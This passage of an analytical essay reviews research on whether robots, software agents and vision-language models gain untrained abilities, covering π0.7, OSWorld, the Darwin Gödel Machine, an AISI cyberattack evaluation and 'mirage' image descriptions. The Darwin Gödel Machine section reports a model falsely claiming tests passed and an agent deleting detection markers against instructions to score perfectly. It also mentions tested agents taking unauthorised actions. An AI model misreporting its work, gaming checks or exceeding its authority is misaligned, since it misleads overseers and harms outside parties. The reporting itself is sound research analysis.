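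The benefit of human recordings depended on the model's earlier training. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models whose earlier robot training covered 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available combinations of scene and task. A sixth model had also trained on other kinds of robot. Human recordings didn't help the models with 0% or 25%, but they clearly helped those with 75% or more, and the sixth model benefited most. For the dresser, they may have done some harm to the models with 50% or less.

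The egg task shows most clearly that the earlier robot training changed how much the model learned from the human recordings. As that training became more varied, the robot's sorting score rose steeply when the model also had the recordings, but soon stopped improving when it didn't. Better handling of eggs would have helped in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

The researchers describe this as transfer emerging past a "critical threshold". Their results are stronger evidence that varied robot training matters than that a threshold exists. They compared only six levels of training, which makes a sudden change hard to locate. The spice and dresser tasks also used all-or-nothing scores, which can make gradual improvement look sudden (as in the dispute over emergence in language models). A wider range of scenes and tasks presumably also meant more recordings, so variety may not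 be the only cause.

### Do human and robot representations have to overlap?

Kareer and colleagues suggest that varied training leads a model to represent an action in much the same way whether a person or a robot performs it. If so, what it learns about a hand placing an egg also applies to a gripper placing an egg. They plotted activity from the last layer of the model's vision-language part using t-SNE, which draws a flat map with similar patterns close together. With little earlier training, the human and robot recordings formed separate clusters, which overlapped more as the training became more varied.

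This fits their explanation, but better training could produce both the overlap and the performance without one causing the other. A t-SNE map also distorts distances, so it is a poor way to measure how far apart two groups are.

In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a more precise measure, dividing the distance between the average human and average robot representations by the spread within each group. They kept the robot data fixed and trained models on between 1% and 100% of about 1,850 hours of first-person video. As the amount of video grew, the human and robot representations moved closer together in a vision-language-action model, which agrees with the earlier finding.

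They also tested a world-action model, which predicts future video as well as the robot's movements. Its human and robot representations did not consistently move closer together in any of the four layers examined, but human video still helped it. On recordings from a real two-armed robot, increasing the human video from 1% to 100% reduced the model's error in predicting wrist position by 18.8%, compared with 20.2% for the vision-language-action model.

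A model can learn from human video even if its representations of human and robot data don't overlap. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that only has to produce movements can ignore the difference between a hand and a gripper, while a model that has to predict video must represent it. π0.5 may still rely on overlap to transfer what it learns. Researchers could test this by pushing the two sets of representations apart during training and checking whether human video still helps.

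This study varied the human video and not the robot training, so it doesn't test the threshold. Extra video mainly improved predictions of where the wrist should go, while predictions of wrist rotation and finger position did not consistently improve. That fits the earlier results, because sorting eggs by colour depends on knowing which carton to reach for, and the robot already knew how to pick up an egg.

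The effect on completed tasks is less certain. In simulated kitchens, the vision-language-action model's success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8%, and the world-action model's from 39.6% to 45.4%. Each figure comes from 240 trials, so the gains are 13 and 14 extra successes, which could easily be due to chance.

### How π0.7 works

In April 2026 Physical Intelligence announced π0.7, a successor to π0.5. The company says the model can carry out tasks for which nobody had collected training data. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues describe the model, which has about 5 billion parameters. A vision-language model processes pictures from up to four cameras, and a smaller network turns its output into the next 50 steps of movement.

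The main change in π0.7 is in the instructions it can receive. Besides a task such as "clean the kitchen", they can include the current step ("open the fridge door"), the desired speed and quality, and a *goal image*, a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate image generator with 14 billion parameters makes a new goal image whenever the step changes or four seconds have passed.

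The quality labels let π0.7 learn from bad recordings, including failures. Suppose 60% of recordings show a careful way of folding that works 90% of the time, and the rest show a sloppy way that works 40% of the time. A model that imitates both in proportion will succeed about

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%

of the time. If the recordings carry quality labels, the model can learn to tell the two ways apart, and a user who asks for the highest quality should get the careful way, with its 90% success rate. Ai and colleagues tested this by training eight versions on folding data of varying quality. With the labels, performance kept improving as they added worse recordings. Without the labels, it could decline.

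### Folding a shirt with different arms

Most of the company's recordings of laundry folding came from small, light two-armed robots, and none came from a robot with two UR5e arms, which are industrial arms that are longer, much heavier and harder to control precisely. π0.7 could still fold shirts with the UR5e arms. Each attempt started with a shirt lying flat on a table and counted as a success only if it earned full marks for making three folds and for the quality of the result.

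The researchers compared π0.7 with ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had an average of 375 hours of experience controlling robots remotely but had never folded a shirt with these arms.

| | Average progress | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with goal images | 85.6% | 80% |
| Human operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |

The results make it likely that π0.7 can usually fold a shirt with these arms, but they can't establish that it does so as reliably as the operators. The operators made three attempts each, 30 in total, but no number of successes in 30 attempts gives 80.6% (24 gives 80% and 25 gives 83.3%). The paper doesn't state how many attempts π0.7 made. If it also made 30, a measured rate of 80% would be compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 90%.

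The robot also changed its technique. People controlling the small robot often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, whereas π0.7 grasped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms. In another task, people used one of the small robot's arms to hold a bag open while the other put a shirt inside. A UR5e arm did the task alone by lifting the shirt over the bag.

Nobody demonstrated these techniques for these tasks on the UR5e arms, but the training data did include other tasks on those arms, such as putting a pouch into a backpack. π0.7 may have learned from those recordings how the arms usually grasp things, and combined this with a folding sequence learned from the small robot. Checking how the UR5e arms approach objects in the training data would help settle this.

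Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 could fold towels and shirts without the goal images but did significantly better with them, and the 80% figure is for folding with them. The image generator had learned from web images and videos of people as well as robots, so it could supply a picture of a plausible next stage of the fold. Folding a shirt this reliably therefore depends on both π0.7 and the image generator.

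### Loading an air fryer

The air fryer task shows more clearly how much the robot's success depends on human help. When someone told the robot to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, it made a few false starts and then did only part of the task, according to Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person talked it through opening the air fryer, picking up the sweet potato, putting it inside and closing the air fryer.

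π0.7 produced the movements needed to carry out the coach's plan. This is a real achievement, since the company's earlier models did very badly even with coaching. π0.7 did even better when it also received goal images.

The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train another version of the model to write the step-by-step instructions. With these, the robot loaded the air fryer without a person's help, roughly as well as it had with live coaching. People had taught the order of the steps, but nobody had demonstrated the arm movements by remote control.

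| Task | Help the robot received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a French press, scooping rice, wiping headphones | One instruction | Worked about equally well with and without goal images |
| Folding a shirt with UR5e arms | Goal images | 80% success |
| Loading an air fryer | One instruction | Completed only part of the task |
| Loading an air fryer | Coaching at each step | Much better, and better still with goal images |
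| Loading an air fryer | Steps from a model trained on the coaching | Close to the result with live coaching |

The short tasks in the first row are the best evidence of what π0.7 can do on its own. The researchers had not deliberately collected robot data for any of them. Ai and colleagues say that success rates often exceed 90% on tasks from the training data and are between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

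### New actions or recombined ones?

It is hard to know how new these tasks were to the model. After a lot of searching, Physical Intelligence found two of its own recordings in which a robot handled an air fryer. According to the labels, the robot slid the basket into the fryer in one and set the basket on a counter in the other. The company also found related recordings from a different robot arm in DROID, a public collection. It says these episodes look quite different from what its robot did in the test, but at least one of the four scored steps, closing the air fryer, had a close precedent. The model had probably also learned from web images what an air fryer looks like.

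Ai and colleagues accept that π0.7 may be "remixing" skills from other situations, and argue that this is essentially what they want. A user who needs a sweet potato cooked doesn't care whether the robot learned to pull handles from air fryers or from drawers. This seems right in practice, and it fits the definition of an action capacity, which depends on what a system can reliably bring about, not on whether every component is new. But how the robot reuses skills matters for predicting what it will do next. If π0.7 combines skills freely, it should manage many unfamiliar appliances, but if it relies on close precedents, it may fail on an appliance that has none.

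One experiment gives some support to free combination. The researchers retrained their model without the 20% of the robot data that had the most varied tasks. It did much worse on new short tasks than a model retrained without a random 20%, so variety matters as well as quantity, as it did for learning from human video. However, the most varied data is also the most likely to contain a close precedent for an unusual task, so the result doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

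Success at reversing a familiar task is harder to explain by similar examples in the training data. That data contained many recordings of robots putting dishes in a dish bin and rubbish in a rubbish bin. When the researchers asked for the opposite, π0.7 did much better than earlier models, which had trouble departing from the usual pattern. It could also move food from a microwave to a fridge, although the company had collected recordings only of robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave. The goal images were critical to that success, so the image generator may have contributed much of the flexibility.

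Physical Intelligence chose all of these tasks and ran the tests on its own robots. In a more demanding test, another laboratory would choose the appliances, search the training data for precedents before the robot tries the appliances, and publish the number of attempts with each kind of help.

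## Have software agents gained abilities nobody trained?

A robot's motors limit what it can learn to do. A software agent, meaning a language model that acts on a computer through tools, is much less limited, because a single general tool can give it access to most of the computer's functions.

### A few tools, many actions

On a command line, an agent writes a command, the computer runs it, and the agent receives the result as text. An agent that knows 50 commands can arrange them in 50³ = 125,000 sequences of three. Most would be useless, but nobody has to anticipate the useful ones. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, tested agents on fixing bugs in real software and gave them only a command line, which they used to search and edit the files.

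Better models also need fewer special tools. Schneier on Security's *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* quotes Anthropic's report that its newer models could carry out multistage attacks on test networks with standard open-source software. Earlier models could do this only with a custom toolkit, so the change was in how much the model contributed.

An agent can also write its own programs, as CodeVision did to process images, and save them for later. *Voyager* (2023) describes an early example that played Minecraft. *VoyagerVision* (2025) explains that one component chose the next task based on Voyager's surroundings and possessions, a second wrote code to control the player, and a third checked the result. If the player lacked the iron for a sword, for example, the third component reported this and Voyager tried again. Voyager saved working programs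 in a library, and later programs could build on them.

Voyager could use its library of stored programs to solve new tasks in a new Minecraft world. But its designers had told it to look for new skills and had supplied the programming interface that moved the player. Its language model had probably also learned a lot about Minecraft from the web.

### From a calculator to other programs

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could use a mouse and keyboard to operate programs that have only a graphical interface. The model receives a picture of the screen, works out how many pixels the cursor must move, and clicks. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, the company deliberately trained it to count pixels. The rest of this training used only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and the company was surprised by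 how quickly the skill carried over to other software.

The model's skill carried over to programs outside its training, but only to a limited extent. On OSWorld, a test of tasks in ordinary desktop software, the model scored 14.9%, compared with 7.7% for the next-best model of its kind and 70% to 75% for people. It couldn't yet drag or zoom, and it could miss a notification that disappeared between two screenshots. Anthropic didn't report separate scores for programs inside and outside the training, so the results don't show how much of the skill carried over.

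The model had probably read many descriptions of how people use spreadsheets and browsers, so it may have mainly needed to learn how to point and click. Anthropic similarly says that computer use mostly lets a model apply skills it already has. Nobody trained the model on every program it could use, but from the start the company meant the training to teach a general skill that would work in unfamiliar programs.

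By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on a revised version of OSWorld. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) argues that such scores overstate what agents can do, because the tasks are short. Its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the original tasks. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records, respond to a message that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

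Opus 4.8 did best at publication but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Its average score with partial credit was 54.8%. Since the completed tasks contributed 20.6 points to that average, it earned about

(54.8 − 20.6) / 0.794 = 43%

of the credit on the tasks it didn't complete. The agents could usually click the right buttons and write working code. More often, they forgot a requirement, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes. An agent can therefore reliably perform most of the actions in an expense claim without being able to reliably file one.

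Newer models have come out since, but not every later score is comparable. For example, the agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) could use a command line as well as the screen, while most of the official baselines used only the screen. It also used one model, qwen3.7-plus, as the agent, the simulated user and the judge, although a model's judgement determines only about 12% of the total score.

### An agent that rewrote its own code

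In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let an agent change its own tools. Their system tested each change, unlike a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement.

The first agent consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a command line and an editor that could only display or overwrite whole files. In each round, another language model, OpenAI's o1, read a record of an agent's failures and proposed an improvement. The agent then edited its own code, and the new version took a set of programming tests. The system added versions that could still edit code to an archive, from which it chose agents to modify. The connection strengths in the agent's language model never changed.

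The chance of choosing an agent was proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where a is the share of tests it solved and n is the number of working versions already made from it. An agent that solved half the tests and had three such versions has a weight of 0.125. One that solved only 40% but had none has a weight of 0.27, so the system is about twice as likely to choose it. This helped because a change that lowers the score can prepare the way for a better one. The best agent's ancestry included two such setbacks, and a system that always modified its latest version reached only 23.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of faults in real software.

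After 80 rounds, the best agent could view selected lines of a file and replace an exact piece of text. It could also make several attempts at a problem and use a language model to choose among them. The researchers ran the system separately on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

| Test and language model | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
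| SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The second and fourth rows show the results of running the finished agent with a different language model. Zhang and colleagues interpret both as signs that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench result supports this, but the gain of about one point on Polyglot hardly does.

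Much of the progress didn't require the agent to improve itself. When the first agent made all the changes to its successors, the best of them scored 39.0% on SWE-bench, a gain of 19 points, compared with 30 when the agents improved themselves. A human-designed agent using the same language model scored 51.0% on the same 200 problems.

The tools were not very new. Anthropic had reported that, in its own coding agent for the same model, replacing an exact piece of text was the most reliable way to edit files. The tool that the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote uses the same names as Anthropic's for its two inputs, "old_str" and "new_str", so one of the language models may have reproduced the design from its training data. The researchers had also asked o1 to look for better or new tools, but let it choose which ones.

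The first agent could already display selected lines and replace text through its command line, which is what the new editor does. The new tools made these actions easier to get right. Since an action capacity depends on reliability, the system as a whole gained some capacity, but the language model itself gained none if we draw the boundary more narrowly around it, as Harding and Sharadin do.

Later findings make the SWE-bench scores harder to interpret. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the full set's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how tests can fail conceptually correct code because the model renamed a method. These flaws affect the 50% score more than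 the improvement from 20%, because both agents used the same language model and the same problems. But better tools may also have helped the model apply solutions it remembered.

Some later agents change their tools while they work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one such agent, Live-SWE-Agent, which repairs software.

### False reports of tool use

Zhang and colleagues found that when the record of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's work became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed result without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

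Researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for a way to stop a model from falsely reporting that it had used a tool. The software added markers to the record whenever the model used a tool. If those markers also appeared in text the model had written, a hidden program counted this as a false report. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by detecting and removing false reports. Another scored a perfect 2 by removing the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model then had no markers to copy, so the program found no false reports even if the model was still making them.

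The perfect score therefore did not show whether the agent had solved the problem, much as some of Layzell's circuits scored well without oscillating. The researchers discovered this by examining what the agent had changed. They also found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the checking program.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network to test whether models can carry out a long cyberattack. The exercise has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Opus 4.6.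 In May, AISI reported 6 completions in 10 attempts.

If every step must succeed and failures are independent, a 30% chance of finishing requires a 96.3% success rate per step, and a 60% chance requires 98.4%. A small improvement in reliability can therefore double the number of completed attacks. With only ten attempts in each case, the difference between 3 and 6 completed attacks could also be due to chance.

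Whether a 30% success rate is good enough depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If an attacker can try ten times without consequences, at least one attempt will succeed 97% of the time. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real company might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

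AISI had instructed the model to attack, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that agents being tested had taken unauthorised actions, some of which affected outside organisations.

### Did nobody train Mythos Preview's security skills?

Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train these skills and describes them as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* makes the stronger claim that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. A developer can train a model on many examples of a skill without making that skill a target, so Anthropic's statement could be true even if the stronger claim is false.

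There is reason to doubt that software agents gained their security skills without being trained in them. In *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), Anthropic said it had invested in improving Claude's ability to find, analyse and fix vulnerabilities, and it credited this work for Claude Sonnet 4.5's security skills. If Anthropic used any of the same material to train Mythos Preview six months later, that model also had direct practice at some of these skills.

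*Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation, describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Outsiders can't search it for security exercises, but it almost certainly contained some descriptions of software flaws, because people publish a great many of them on the web.

Ordinary coding practice overlaps with security work. If a program sets aside space for ten characters but accepts twelve, a programmer fixing the fault and an attacker exploiting it both have to notice it first. Training a model to repair faults therefore also trains it to find some security weaknesses.

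Exploiting a weakness takes further skill. Epoch AI examined about fifteen security benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. In its 2025 account, Anthropic had mentioned finding and fixing vulnerabilities but not exploiting them, which gives some support to its claim about Mythos Preview. But programmers often have to construct an input that triggers a fault before they can fix it, which is useful practice for developing exploits.

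Developers sometimes train security skills directly. SecurityBrief Asia reports that OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify software vulnerabilities. This doesn't show that Anthropic did the same with Mythos Preview, but such a skill isn't evidence of untaught ability unless the developer can show how it trained the model.

It is plausible that nobody at Anthropic made exploit development a training target, but much less plausible that the model learned it without relevant examples. Anthropic could test this by training two smaller models, one on its usual data and one on the same data without the security material, and comparing how well they develop exploits. If the second model did nearly as well, general coding practice would be the likely source of the skill. If it did much worse, the security material must have taught the first model much of what it could do.

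## When a model answers a question about an image, has it looked?

Suppose someone shows a vision-language model a photograph of a kitchen and asks whether it contains a sink. The model correctly says yes. It may have detected the sink, or it may have relied on the knowledge that most kitchens have one, or on a correlated cue, such as a draining board. The wording of a question can also reveal the answer, since asking about "the towel next to the sink" implies that there is a sink.

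### Withholding the image

If a test has 100 questions with four options each, and 60 can be answered from the text alone, a model that ignores the images would get those 60 right and about 10 of the other 40 by guessing. A score of about 70% on this test is therefore no evidence that a model used the images.

Researchers can correct for this by running the test a second time without the images. If w is the score with images and n the score without them, then

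(w − n) / (1 − n)

estimates how many of the questions that the model fails without an image it can answer with one. It assumes that an image never turns a right answer into a wrong one. In the example n is 70%, so a model that scores 70% with images gets 0, and one that scores 85% gets 0.15 / 0.30 = 50%.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran six well-known tests this way on four commercial models. One was MMMU-Pro, a set of 1,730 academic questions with pictures, whose makers had already removed questions that text-only models could solve. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered 76.0% of the questions correctly with the pictures and still answered 47.9% (829) correctly without them. The formula gives 54%, so GPT-5.1 did use the pictures, but much less than its score with them suggests.

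Across the six tests, the models kept 70% to 80% of their scores on average when they received no images. The score without images was always larger than the gain from adding them. This is less serious than it sounds, because part of the score without images can come from guessing. For example, one test consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, on which guessing gives 50%. A model that scored 90% with the scans and only guessed without them would gain 40 points from the scans, less than the 50 it got by guessing.

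The wording of the run without the image also matters. GPT-5.1 usually did worse when researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they simply left the image out. A study that asked the model to guess in this way would therefore overestimate how much the images contributed.

Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images, and scored the models on the remaining questions with the images included.

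| Test | GPT-5.1, all questions | GPT-5.1, remaining | Gemini 3 Pro, all questions | Gemini 3 Pro, remaining | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 67.1% | 81.0% | 72.8% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 41.1% | 77.8% | 52.3% | 20% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 15.4% | 68.8% | 23.2% | 20% |

The MMMU-Pro scores are good evidence that both models used the images, but the MicroVQA scores provide hardly any. The remaining MicroVQA questions are an unusual selection, though, because they include those whose wording led all three models to a wrong answer, so the models may make better use of microscope images on ordinary questions.

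The same researchers also showed how much a model can infer from a test's wording. They trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a collection about chest X-rays, without the images. On new questions from the collection, it outperformed all the commercial models tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists had not practised on 100,000 of the test's own questions, so the comparison is unfair to them. But a test that a model can pass without seeing the X-rays does not measure the ability to read them.

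### Descriptions of images that were never sent

Asadi and colleagues use *mirage* to mean a model's confident description of an image it never received. They asked models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. For most of them, the rate rose to 90–100% when the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence.

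The descriptions were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate and diagnosed a stroke from a brain scan. When asked what tissue was on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, falsely stating that one image was attached. Overall, it diagnosed a disease much more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common diagnoses. The false statement makes mirages much more frequent. In the companies' ordinary chat programs, without such a statement, the models more often detected that the image was missing. But software that passes images to a model may add a similar line automatically, so a failed upload could still lead to an invented diagnosis.

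A mirage shows that a model will answer without evidence, but not that it ignores an image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image to identify those that did not depend on it. But the answers can match even when the model used the image. Asked whether a kitchen photograph shows a sink, a model might guess "yes" without the photograph, and also say "yes" after detecting the sink. The study therefore treats the comparison as only a proxy, and tests whether a probe can predict its result from the model's internal activity.

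### Changing the picture

Withholding the image can't show whether a model relies on an object or on a cue correlated with it, because it removes both. To test for this, researchers have to change the object and leave the rest of the picture alone.

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on POPE, which asks whether a photograph contains a particular object. Without the images, all seven fell to about the level of guessing, so the text alone was not enough. The researchers then altered photographs that did contain the object by blacking out the object's own pixels, blacking out a whole rectangle around it, or having an image generator replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often five of the models still said the object was there.

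| Model | Original photograph | Object blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

The second column is weak evidence against the models, because blacking out a baseball glove leaves a glove-shaped hole, and a person might reasonably say that a glove was there. When a black rectangle hid the outline, every model said yes less often. The last column is the most worrying, because Gemma 3 said yes half the time even though the right answer is no unless the photograph contained a second object of the same kind. These models clearly respond to the object, since replacing it changed many of their answers, but they also rely heavily on its usual surroundings.

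A yes-or-no answer can hide part of the effect. Lan and colleagues therefore also measured

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no),

where p is the probability the model gives to each answer. With natural logarithms, a Δ of 4 means odds of 55 to 1 in favour of yes, and a Δ of 1 means odds of 2.7 to 1. The model says yes in both cases. All three changes lowered Δ, even though many answers stayed the same.

Blank, noisy and missing images are not interchangeable as controls. When Qwen3-VL-32B could choose "unknown" as an answer, it did so for 81% of images that were mostly random noise, for 5% of images that were three-quarters black, and never when there was no image.

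People also guess from context, which is often sensible because gloves, for example, are common at baseball games. They can also learn to talk about visible things without seeing them, so fluent description is poor evidence of sight in people as well as in models. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) reviews evidence that children blind from birth use "look", "see" and colour words correctly from an early age, although they know fewer words for things that can be seen but not touched, such as the moon.

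But this reply doesn't excuse the answers about replaced objects. Someone who assumes at a glance that a player is wearing a glove can look again when asked about it, and will probably notice that he is holding a teapot. It is an open question whether people in a hurry make as many mistakes as Gemma 3, but researchers could find out by testing them on the same altered photographs.

### Tests designed to force looking

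Some researchers have built tests that are hard to pass without using the picture. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced one such test, MMVP, built from pairs of pictures that clearly differ but that CLIP represents as similar. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions, and many vision-language models used it as their *visual encoder*, the part that turns a picture into numbers for the language part to use. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading vision model at the time, had trouble with simple questions about all nine kinds of visual pattern tested.

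Pairs also allow stricter scoring. *ESC* (2026) reports MMVP results both by question and by pair, where a pair counts only if both answers are right. If the same question has opposite answers for the two pictures, a model that answers without using the pictures will get 50% of the questions right but none of the pairs.

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, modelled their test on the ones opticians use. They objected that models could answer many existing test questions from the text or from memory. Berman and Deng, in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, cite "Are these circles touching?" as a question that models with strong results on charts failed to answer correctly. The test is still hard for small models, though larger ones may do much better. In April 2026, Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind*, a table of published results, listed scores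 of 61.9 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 40.2 for GPT-5 Nano.

BLINK, also from 2024, has 14 tasks that people can do almost at a glance, such as judging which of two points is nearer. People score 95.7%, according to *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026). On one of the tasks, comparing how dark two surfaces are, *The Cost of Language* (2026) reports a score of 32.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from 2025. Guessing would do about as well, because the task has three possible answers: either surface is darker, or the two are similar (*Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*, 2024).

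Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help. *BLINK-Twice* (2025), a harder successor to *BLINK*, found that models reasoning in words still depend on what they initially extracted from the picture.

### Comparisons with children and adults

Chen and colleagues based BabyVision on textbooks and visual development tests for children under 12. Its 388 questions cover tasks such as following a line through a tangle, finding a matching shape and counting stacked blocks. About two-thirds aren't multiple choice, so guessing helps little. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%. On counting blocks, the adults scored 100% and the best model 20.5%.

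The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did better but scored about 20 percentage points, or four questions, below the six-year-olds. All the children came from one school, so the ages are only a rough guide. *KidVis* (2026), a similar test, included only three children, aged six and seven, who averaged 95.3 out of 100.

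### Is the visual encoder at fault?

Another reply is that models take in the necessary detail but lose it when they put it into words. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues express this view in their subtitle, "Failing to translate detailed visual features into words". Chen and colleagues offer a similar explanation. In one of their examples, Gemini 3 Pro Preview described a tangled line as a series of turns, switched to another line at a crossing and ended at the wrong bin.

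If words were the only obstacle, a system that draws its answers should avoid it. Chen and colleagues gave 280 of the tasks to image generators, which had to mark the solution on the picture. The best generator, Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3% of these tasks but none of the mazes. This is only weak evidence against the idea that words are the only obstacle, because the generators are different systems and were scored differently.

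Other studies place the fault earlier. *Eyes Wide Shut?* found that visual patterns that are hard for CLIP also tend to be hard for vision-language models. We would expect this if the encoder had discarded the difference between two pictures, because the language part could not then recover it. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026), in *VRIQ*, conclude that models fail visual IQ puzzles mainly because they extract the wrong facts from the picture, and less because they reason badly. The language part could still be at fault, because it also helps to extract the facts.

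The fault probably differs from task to task. *The Cost of Language* studied six BLINK tasks and found that language competed with the visual information on some and was needed on others, though it classified the tasks this way after the results were known.

Altered pictures can help locate a failure. If a probe on the encoder's output detects that a teapot has replaced the glove, but the model still reports a glove, the language part either did not pick up the change or gave it too little weight. If no probe can detect the replacement, the failure is more likely in the encoder. For a user, the model has failed to perceive the teapot in either case.

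### Do newer models look more carefully?

BabyVision scores rose quickly in 2026. The table combines results from Chen and colleagues with those that the developers Kimi (2026) and Alibaba's Qwen published alongside new models.

| | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.6% | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |
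| Kimi K3 | – | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 88.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 90.5% |
| Adults | 94.1% | – |

The best systems therefore no longer do far worse than adults on this test. But the models with the highest scores could write and run programs, for example to enlarge part of a picture or trace a line pixel by pixel. Using code raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by about 20 points. Training on similar questions may explain some of the remaining improvement, since Chen and colleagues also collected 1,400 training questions of the same kinds and developers can easily make more.

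Progress on other visual tests is less impressive. On PerceptionBench, Kimi's own test of basic perception, GPT-5.6 Sol did best with 59.7%. On ZeroBench, Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 each scored 23% without code, even though a question counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

A higher score also doesn't show that a model has stopped relying on context. Asadi and colleagues withheld images from commercial models released in 2025, and Lan and colleagues tested open models from 2025 or earlier on altered pictures. Kimi reports MMMU-Pro scores between 81% and 83% for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, all with the images. GPT-5.1 scored 76% with the images and 48% without them.

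## Do these capacities amount to flexible perception?

A system can detect edges or count characters well, but in only one way. People describe the same thing differently depending on what they need. For example, someone leaving a room treats the door as an exit, while someone painting the door treats it as a surface. *Flexible perception* is perception that changes what it picks out, and how, to suit the task and the situation. Two theories, one from AI research and one from the study of vision, suggest how to test for it.

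### Descriptions built for a purpose

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) criticised AI programs that started from descriptions a person had written. A program that looked for analogies, for instance, received a list of relevant facts about each situation and only had to match the lists. They thought choosing those facts was a large part of the problem.

Chalmers and colleagues used DNA as an example. Comparing it to a zipper requires describing it as two strands that separate, while comparing it to a computer program requires describing it as information that a cell translates into working parts. A description written in advance for one comparison would be little use for the other. They concluded that perception can't be a separate module that delivers finished descriptions to the rest of the mind. *The computational modeling of analogy making* (2002) lists the steps that researchers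 usually thought necessary for analogy making, such as recognising a similar case and mapping one case onto the other, and notes that Chalmers and colleagues wanted to add building descriptions during the process.

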